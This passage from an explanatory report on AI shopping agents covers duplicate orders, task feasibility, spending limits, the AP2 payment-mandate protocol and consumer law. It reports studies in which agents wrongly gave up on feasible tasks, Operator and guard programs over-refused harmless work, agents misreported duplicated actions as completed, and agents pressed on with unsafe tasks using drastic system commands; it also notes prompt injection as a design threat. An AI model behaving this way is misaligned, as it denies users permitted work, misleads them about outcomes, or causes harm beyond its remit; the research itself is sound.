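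Checking the order history can lower *q*, but not always to zero. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email and other work. The agents called the services directly instead of using web pages, but the uncertainty was the same. When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the original request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and even the strong models created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

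Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request might take. Until a delayed order appears, it looks exactly like a failed one to the agent. An agent that eventually retries after a failure will therefore also retry if the delay is long enough, and the user will get two orders.

Waiting helps when delays are short. With a fixed 90-second delay, a rule of waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly the intended result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting five minutes succeeded in 67% of runs and waiting an hour in 84%.

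Keys worked better than waiting when delays varied this much. When every service accepted them, agents got exactly the intended result in 92% of runs with the varying delays. With the fixed delay, keys cut the duplicate rate from 61% to 9% across four models, but the two-minute wait worked better. Most of the remaining duplicates came from first attempts that had no key. But a browser agent usually can't add a key to a shop's checkout, because the shop's own page sends the request.

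Even where keys exist, an agent can pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key alongside an invalid one. It reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models in the same family chose the correct key every time.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) turns the advice to check first into a procedure. After an unclear response, software around the model waits and then checks for the intended result. It stops if the result is there, retries with the same key if the result is definitely absent, and waits and checks again if the check is inconclusive. The researchers report significantly fewer duplicates and similar task success in simulated office work with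 a small Gemini model.

The third answer, "inconclusive", matters most for shopping. An order missing from a history that may be a few minutes out of date could still have gone through. The agent could also look for a confirmation email or ask the user whether the card has been charged. Fowler learned of his egg order from a card alert, so a user may know before the agent does.

Asking a person helped in Li's test. When a service offered no way to check an action, the strong models referred the problem to a simulated operator in 87% of the affected runs. They duplicated 13% of those actions, compared with about 30% of actions they could check but that had no key. However, the operator could see exactly what had happened, which a real user often can't.

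### Recognising infeasible tasks, from 2023 to 2026

Telling an agent when to stop can make it give up too early. *WebArena* (2023), an early test, gave agents 812 tasks on copies of websites. A few were infeasible, such as finding a phone number that the shop didn't publish. The researchers told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and it wrongly rejected 54.9% of the feasible tasks. They then removed the instruction.

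| GPT-4's result | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible tasks completed | 8.63% | 13.02% |
| Infeasible tasks recognised | 77.78% | 44.44% |
| Overall success | 11.70% | 14.41% |

GPT-4 became much worse at recognising infeasible tasks, but its overall score still rose because only about 36 tasks were infeasible. The gain on feasible tasks was far smaller than 54.9 points, so GPT-4 would have failed most of the feasible tasks it had rejected even if it had tried them. People who received nearly the same instruction completed 77.30% of the feasible tasks they tried and recognised every infeasible one, so the instruction was workable, though GPT-4 in 2023 couldn't apply it reliably.

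Some current agents are far better at judging when to give up. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), a Huawei team ran Claude Opus 5 on 50 desktop tasks, 14 of them infeasible. With the team's full system, the agent got all 50 right. Without the system's preliminary checks, it still recognised all 14 infeasible tasks and wrongly gave up on one of the 36 feasible ones. That task was to convert a raw photo using only the image editor GIMP. The agent declared it infeasible after finding that the usual add-ons were missing, though earlier runs had completed it.

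These results may overstate the agent's ability because the tasks come from a well-known public test and the team wrote most of the working rules in response to failures it had observed.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, found that agents did much worse on less familiar problems. They took tasks that agents could solve and removed a tool that every successful run had used, such as the payment tool from a payment task. They then asked nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. On retail and airline customer service tasks, which were the closest to ordinary transactions, the rates were 35.5% for GPT-5.5 and 99.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

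A few of those decisions to continue may have been right, because human checkers confirmed that only about 94% of sampled tasks were infeasible. Splitting planning and execution between separate agents cut the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. Whether users would benefit depends on how many feasible tasks the planners also turned down.

### Agents that carry on regardless

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) define "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. They tested nine models on 90 computer tasks. A third of the tasks became harmful in context, a third were ambiguous, and a third were contradictory or impossible. An AI judge recorded whether the agent set out to do something undesirable and whether it succeeded.

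| Model | Set out to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| Mean of all nine models | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Llama's low figure in the last column reflects poor computer skills more than good judgement.

In one task, the user asked for a 20,000 GB swap partition (a reserved area of a disk) on a computer with a 54 GB disk. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the request was unsafe and unrealistic, then carried on because the user had asked for it. Some agents failed in the graphical interface and turned to powerful system commands, which sometimes left the virtual computer unable to start. A shopping agent that can't find the requested filters probably won't do anything so drastic, but it may be just as unlikely to report failure.

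Instructing agents to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Claude Opus 4's rate of setting out to do something undesirable fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 84.4% to 44.4%. WebArena's results are a reason to test such an instruction on feasible tasks too.

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 tasks whose instructions were harmless but which could lead to harm along the way. About half involved traps such as phishing sites or deceptive pop-ups. In the rest, the agent's own work could cause the harm, for example by forwarding a document that contained confidential passwords. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as a failure if any run ended in harm.

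By that measure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 73.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus failed 48.0%. On the tasks without outside traps, they failed 62.4% and 40.4%. Most of the open-source agents failed more than 90% of the full set.

When the Claude models refused, they almost always refused at the first step. This works badly for shopping, where the first sign of trouble may be a changed price on the last page.

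Ding and colleagues also added a safety instruction to 50 tasks that Opus had failed in all three runs. The instruction lowered Opus's failure rate from 100% to 50%, but Sonnet's only from 98% to 84%, and it didn't change the rate for EvoCUA-8B, a small open-source model. A separate guard program called MirrorGuard cut EvoCUA-8B's failures from 100% to 24%. But MirrorGuard also refused 17 of 36 ordinary computer tasks, so part of its safety came from giving up on work it should have done.

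Both studies tested models from early 2026 or earlier on tasks designed to provoke errors, so their rates don't show how often a late 2026 agent wrongly continues during everyday shopping.

### Refusals that follow company policy

An agent may also decline a task that it could finish but that its maker has prohibited. If it refuses to pay a user's rent by bank transfer for this reason, the refusal isn't evidence of whether it understood the bank's website. This is still underreach for the user, but making the agent more persistent or better at reading pages won't fix it.

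OpenAI designed Operator to decline high-risk tasks such as banking transactions, and in an internal test it declined 94% of them. It was also too cautious with harmless requests. On a test that penalises unnecessary refusals, Operator scored 55%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. OpenAI said it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious.

The 55% comes from a test that OpenAI developed for conversations in ChatGPT. The harmless requests in it probably resemble forbidden ones more than a grocery order does, so the figure doesn't mean that Operator refused nearly half of its users' errands. The gap between the two models is still large enough to suggest that the training against harmful tasks made Operator more likely to refuse acceptable ones too.

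Six months later, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent refused 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. The original Operator refused 92% of such tasks, and its o3 version refused 98%. ChatGPT agent also refused 97.0% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling, and 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy.

A lower refusal rate on transfers is a failure under OpenAI's rules, although it may suit users who want the transfer. ChatGPT agent also still refused needlessly. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, many of its wrong answers came from declining to answer when it had enough information. That test involves no web pages, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent refused ordinary purchases.

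### Making it easier to stop at the right time

Huawei's team built several features into its system to help the agent decide when to stop. Before the main agent acts, a separate pass inspects the relevant files and programs without changing them. This pass can end the task only if it records what it found and gives a reason. If the task seems infeasible but the pass has not found evidence of this, the main agent tries the normal method once. If an action later fails three times in the same way, the software advises the agent to change its approach. After six such failures, it blocks the action.

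Without the preliminary checks and the knowledge they supplied, the agent failed three more of the 50 tasks. It wrongly abandoned only one of these, and in the other two it missed a convention that the checks would have revealed. So the checks helped mostly by providing information about how to do the work.

The same system helps the agent avoid losing work when it reaches its step limit. It shows the agent how many actions remain and reminds it to save after six unsaved edits. On 93 tasks that used several programs, the score fell by 5.5 to 6.6 percentage points when the team switched off these features along with other memory aids and the warnings about repeated failures. The team ran each version once and did not test saving separately, so the effect of saving alone is unknown. In a shop, saving progress means leaving the filters in the basket, and an agent near its limit should do that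 rather than rush to place the order.

When the agent does need help, it should ask a specific question so that the user has something to decide. For example, "The filters cost $11 with delivery on Friday or $14 with delivery tomorrow. Which would you like?" is more useful than "I'm having trouble, should I continue?" Prompting Claude Sonnet 5 to ask about missing details raised its success in the phone-errand test by Ning and colleagues, but also made it ask many unnecessary questions.

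An agent that has to stop should hand over what it has finished and explain what is left. Agents don't do this well on their own. Li's agents could list actions with uncertain outcomes in their final report, but in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, they reported the task as completed. The software around the agent can partly correct this by recording every timeout and adding it to the final message. For the coffee filters, that message might read: "The page timed out after I clicked 'Place order'. I found no order in your history ten minutes later, but it may still appear. I have not tried again."

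## Spending limits, payment records and who bears the loss

The agent could have retried the timed-out order for coffee filters more safely if it had paid with a single-use card number, which a bank issues for one payment. The bank would have declined the second charge if the first order had gone through. Otherwise, the number would still have worked.

A confirmation or an automatic reviewer helps only if a person or a model detects the problem, but a spending limit holds regardless of the agent's reasoning, because the bank only has to compare the payment with a rule.

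### Limits the agent can't change

When someone pays by card, the shop sends the card's issuer a request that includes the amount and the shop's identity, and the issuer can refuse the request based on either. The last limit below also depends on the shop providing a record of the basket.

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use number | A duplicate order, a later subscription charge | One wrong order of any size |
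| Maximum amount | An expensive mistake | Any unwanted order under the maximum |
| One named shop | A purchase anywhere else | The wrong product from that shop |
| Expiry date | An order after the user has lost interest | A wrong order before then |
| Payment token tied to one basket | Any change after approval | A basket that was already wrong |

A payment token replaces the card number and works only under set conditions. Users can combine several conditions, for example in a single-use number that allows up to $20 at one grocery service.

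That limit would have blocked Fowler's $31.43 egg order, which a $50 limit would have allowed. Either limit would have been useless if his ordinary card had stayed saved in the Instacart account, because Operator could have paid with that card instead.

Tight limits also cause underreach. A grocery service may reserve more than the basket total because the final weight of the vegetables can vary, so a card with a $20 limit could decline an $18 order. A shop that sends an order in two parcels may charge for each one separately, and a single-use card number would decline the second charge.

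Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) passes on a simpler version of the same idea, giving the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. This caps the total loss as long as the bank doesn't allow overdrafts on the account.

The issuer can't use any of these card limits to catch an order for the wrong shoe size, because it doesn't normally learn what is in the basket. To catch that error, someone has to compare the basket with a record of what the user wanted.

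### What the user signs

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, and within what limits. The best-documented system for creating these records is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. AP2 splits the record into a "checkout mandate", which lists for the shop the items the agent may buy, and a "payment mandate", which specifies for the payment companies how much the agent may pay and to whom. AP2's use of "payment mandate" is therefore narrower than the definition above.

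According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase with the user present works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates for that basket.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the user what the mandates contain. The user approves with a fingerprint or something similar, and the software signs both.
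4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the user's wallet provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches the current basket.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token covers this basket and processes the payment.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates carry a code calculated from the shop's signed basket. If anyone changes an item or a price, the code no longer matches, so nobody can use an approval for $76 shoes to pay for something else.

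The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. Each check has to run in ordinary code, even if the shop or wallet provider uses an AI agent for other work. This way, a model that may have misread the basket doesn't also decide whether the basket matches the mandate.

Step 3 serves much the same purpose as Operator's confirmation before a purchase, but the agent can't skip it, because the payment won't go through without a signature. The screen also shows the shop's own record of the basket instead of the agent's description, though the user still has to read it.

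### When the user is away

A user who wants to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale can't approve a basket that doesn't exist yet. Google added a mode for such purchases in version 0.2 of AP2, released when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards. The donation took place on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

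In this mode, the agent first states its interpretation of the user's request. The user then signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a final basket. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it fills in the details and signs with its own key. The shop and the wallet provider receive both the user's limits and the agent's order and compare them.

| | User present | User away |
|---|---|---|
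| What the user signs | One exact basket and price | Limits on the basket and the price |
| Who signs the final order | The user | The agent |
| What the shop checks | That the basket matches the one the user approved | That the items and the shop are on the user's list |
| What the payment side checks | That the payment is for that basket | That the amount, shop, card and date are within the limits |

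The open mandates also name the agent's key, so another agent that obtained them couldn't use them.

The shop doesn't need to see the maximum price, because the payment side checks the amount. This helps the user, since a shop that knew someone would pay $80 would have little reason to drop its price to $70. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a shop that processes its own payments could see both records.

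A seller that is unsure what the user wants can refuse the agent's signature and ask for the user's. In an example from AP2's first version, a user has signed an instruction to buy two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000, and the seller has three kinds of seats that qualify. The seller can ask the user to choose or sell the agent the cheapest. The designers leave that decision to sellers, who may weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers.

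### Shoes below $80

Suppose a user is looking at women's size 9 running shoes in an invented online shop called Fleetfoot and types, "Buy these shoes if they fall below $80." The agent drafts mandates to buy one pair with the same item number, only from Fleetfoot, for at most $79.99 in total, within the next 30 days. The user signs them and leaves.

The table compares these mandates with a simpler safeguard, a single-use card number that works only at Fleetfoot and has the same maximum and expiry date.

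| What happens next | Card limit | AP2 mandates |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to buy at $85 | Stopped | Stopped |
| Another shop has the shoes for $72 | Stopped | Stopped |
| Fleetfoot's page adds $6 socks to $70 shoes | Goes through | Stopped |
| The agent picks size 10 by mistake at checkout | Goes through | Stopped |
| The agent had already put size 10 in the mandates the user signed | Goes through | Goes through |
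| The user has since bought shoes elsewhere and forgotten about the request | Goes through | Goes through |

The mandates block the purchase of the socks because the basket must contain exactly the listed items and quantities. They could also block preselected insurance like the coach site's if the shop treated it as an item. If the shop added it as a fee, only the maximum price could block it.

The maximum applies to the whole payment. If the shoes drop to $76 and delivery costs $6, the total is $82 and the order fails. The user may have meant the maximum to apply only to the price of the shoes and been willing to pay the total, in which case the limit causes underreach.

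AP2 catches a wrong size only if the item number depends on the size and the right number is in the mandate. In a sample mandate from AP2's documentation, the user authorises an item titled "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The size appears only in the item's code, which ends in "womens_9_0". If the approval screen showed only the title, the user could not notice a wrong size. In *Agents of Commerce*, a DeepLearning.AI article about AP2's first version, the agent asks the user for the size and colour before signing, which would help if the screen then repeated them.

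AP2 has no standard field for some conditions. Its documentation defines limits on the payment date but not the delivery date, so shoes meant for a race on Saturday could arrive on Monday without breaking the mandate. The sample basket includes the shop's return policy, but there is no standard limit requiring that the shoes be returnable. Developers can define new limits, but a shop whose software doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed, which is safe but may prevent the purchase.

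A user can also approve a purchase they never wanted. If the user had typed "Tell me when these fall below $80", an agent could still draft a mandate to buy them. The user could refuse on the approval screen, but people in Yan's experiment often approved actions they hadn't requested.

The documentation's examples are also inconsistent about units, which could mislead developers. The documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, and one sample correctly writes $200 as 20000, but another uses 100.50. If the agent's software wrote $80 as 8000 and the wallet provider's software treated that number as dollars, the limit would be $8,000.

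### Standing instructions

The shoe request is a standing instruction, because the user gives it once and the agent may act on it weeks later. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry date that leaves time for the task. Its sample mandates last one hour, which would suit a ticket sale but not a user waiting for a discount. The longer the mandate lasts, the more likely the user is to have changed their mind, so AP2 also recommends that agents let users see and manage their active mandates.

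A user can let an agent reuse a payment mandate for repeat purchases, for example monthly and up to 12 times. With a limit of $79.99 per payment, the user could lose as much as $959.88 in a year. AP2 has a separate limit for the total budget. Setting it at $160 would allow at most two purchases at the maximum price.

A mandate for a single purchase still needs protection against duplicates. AP2 forbids the agent from submitting a second order under the same mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but they don't have to. Like the single-use card number, this would protect a user whose first order had timed out.

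### Other schemes and their status

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 and first used it for purchases inside ChatGPT. The user picks a product and confirms the order. Stripe then issues a payment token that works for one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop charges the token, ships the product and handles any return.

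When the user is present, this protects against a changed price or shop about as well as AP2 does. The token limits what the shop can charge. The main difference is that AP2's mandates also give the shop and the payment companies a record they can use to check what the user signed. AP2's mode for absent users goes further than that first release, in which the user confirmed each order.

Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?*, a company's guide to AP2, says AP2 can work with OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, because AP2 authorises a purchase but doesn't place the order or move the money. It adds that OpenAI and Stripe's protocol covers only participating shops. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, a law firm's guide, reported that customers could buy Walmart products inside ChatGPT and Gemini, but only in the United States.

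In June, the Australian Treasury (2026) described Mastercard's card-based scheme, Agent Pay, as built around registered agents, verification, tokens in place of card numbers, and controls set by the consumer. *AI shopping arrives in Australia, retailers revolt* (Braue, 2026) reported that by January Mastercard had completed its first Australian purchase by an agent, using a Commonwealth Bank card. Visa's similar product, Intelligent Commerce, lets approved agents buy within spending limits.

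Agent Pay could be easier for users to adopt because they already have the cards, but card controls don't cover the contents of the basket. Mastercard developed a separate system with Google, called Verifiable Intent, to fill that gap. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, presents Verifiable Intent and AP2 as steps towards a common foundation for trust.

By late 2026, companies were still working on the common standards. The FIDO Alliance was developing them from AP2 and Verifiable Intent in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were trying to make their agent protocols work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that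 EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, was developing a way for the companies in a card payment to see what the consumer had authorised, which they didn't routinely share with each other at the time.

AP2's published samples use mock payment companies, so they show that the steps fit together but not how well the system works with real shops. A browser agent that clicks through an ordinary checkout with a saved card bypasses all of AP2's checks. A capped card number would still limit spending there, and for now it is probably the more useful protection for someone with a browser agent.

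### Unauthorised and mistaken payments in the United States

If the agent orders the wrong shoes, the simplest remedy is to return them, because the user doesn't have to prove anything about the agent. But American law gives buyers no general right to return an online order they don't want, so the shop's policy determines whether the user gets a refund and who pays the postage. If the shop refuses a refund, the user has to argue either that there was no valid contract or that the card issuer should reverse the charge.

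The contract argument is weak. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The act's definition of an electronic agent covers any program used to start or answer a transaction without a person's review, which fits a browser agent well. According to the official comments, such a program is like a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The appeals court took a similar view of Perplexity's Assistant in the Amazon case, though it was interpreting a different law.

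The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A user who typed "do not buy" could argue that the order wasn't attributable to them. The shop would answer that the user chose the agent and gave it access to the account.

UETA also lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system cancel the result if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. To cancel, the person must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

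The legislators' typical case was someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website and never sees a page for checking the order. The rule fits an agent's mistake badly, because the error was made by the user's own agent rather than by a person, and most shops show a review page before payment. Even if a court counted the agent's error as the user's, the review page would probably still defeat the claim. The user can still turn to the ordinary law of mistake, which can help when the shop knew or should have known that something was wrong. It might cover an order for 200 pairs of shoes, but it would not cover an order for one pair in the wrong size.

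Payment law separates unauthorised payments from mistaken ones. If a thief uses someone's credit card, federal law limits the cardholder's loss to $50. This limit applies when the person using the card has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from the use. For debit cards, a payment does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the card or its access details, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised.

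| Case | Likely treatment | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the card number | Unauthorised | Report it to the card issuer |
| The agent buys after the user typed "do not buy" | Unsettled, and harder for the user with a debit card | Cancel or return, then dispute |
| The agent buys size 10 for a user who wanted size 9 | Authorised but mistaken | Return |
| The shop sends size 10 after an order for size 9 | The shop's error | Return, or dispute the charge |

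These rules refer to a "person", and a browser agent isn't one, but that probably doesn't help the user. If the agent is only a tool, the cardholder made the payment. If a court compares the agent to a person, it is a person the user gave access to.

Federal rules also let credit card users dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. They must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. A shop that delivers what the agent ordered has delivered as agreed, but a user who refuses the parcel could still argue that they never accepted the shoes. State law would decide whether they had.

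Kiplinger reached a similar conclusion, quoting Aaron Painter, the head of the identity-checking company Nametag: "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility." It names American Express as the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. It also advises users to contact their bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing, take screenshots and revoke the agent's access. Telling the bank that access has been revoked can change how the debit card rules treat later payments.

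### The position in the United Kingdom

British buyers have less need to prove a mistake, because the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 let them cancel most online orders from a business within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though the buyer may have to pay to return the goods. Someone whose agent ordered the wrong size would therefore get most of the money back.

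The right doesn't cover some purchases an agent might make, such as food that spoils quickly, custom-made products, or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. It probably wouldn't have covered Fowler's eggs.

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act gives credit card users further protection. For items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000, the card company shares liability if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the product. A seller that ships what the agent ordered has done neither, so Section 75 doesn't cover the agent's mistake.

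Consumer law could help the buyer if the seller's AI system gave false information. *I'm a consumer rights expert*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March that consumer law applies to AI agents used by retailers. The regulator's statement does not address what happens when the customer's own agent makes the mistake.

### Records without a remedy

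In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents risked outpacing consumer protections and industry standards, and that they could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The banks have an interest in this because they may have to cover fraudulent payments. Their warning was mainly about fraud, scams and data, but the gap in consumer protection also affects people whose agents make mistakes that involve no fraud.

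Mandates can narrow that gap by showing what the user approved. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) argues that this isn't enough. In his example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop records the order, the payment service records the charge, and the agent's maker has the instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate without showing whether the agent had permission for this task.

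Luitel proposes that the agent's maker turn each request into limits that the user approves, and that every step carry a reference number for the task. The shop would check the limits at checkout and block the purchase of the shirt. He writes that AP2 already meets some of these requirements but doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its records, or how an investigator can obtain them.

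A shop that fully followed AP2 would also refuse the shirt order, since there would be no mandate to buy one. The criticism is stronger for orders that pass every check. AP2 should block most purchases that break a signed limit before any money moves, so most remaining disputes will be about purchases within the limits. The record helps the shop in those disputes, for example when the agent wrote down the wrong shoe size and the user signed for it.

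The first version of AP2 partly addressed who bears the loss. It stated that each payment network would define its own liability contracts and that disputes should stay close to existing procedures. A table meant to show how liability might be allocated included one case in which an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the basket, and another in which an agent buys the wrong item without approval. For both cases, the table listed the evidence that would settle what happened, but not who should pay.

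The designers' general principle is that responsibility should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the AI agent only if it made a wrong decision that was crucial to the transaction. One advantage is that the first three already have contracts with one another. But the principle gives the agent's maker little financial reason to prevent small mistakes.

Payment companies present mandates as a benefit to merchants. PayPal argues that without a common standard, fraud would rise and it would be unclear who was accountable. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a payment processor's guide for merchants, says a signed mandate offers "cryptographic certainty that the agent is authorized to act". Merchants have good reason to want this, because a customer can falsely blame an agent for an order they regret, and the merchant can't see the conversation that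 would disprove it.

U.S. legislation has so far also focused on records. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the agent's maker, the shop and the payment service.

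Even without a new law, a card network could require the agent's maker to refund the user whenever the signed limits differed from the request, for example when the user typed "size 9" and the mandate listed size 10. The network would also have to require makers to keep the user's original request and produce it in a dispute, because the standard fields in version 0.2 of AP2 contain only the limits. AP2's first version also included a description of the request as the agent understood it.
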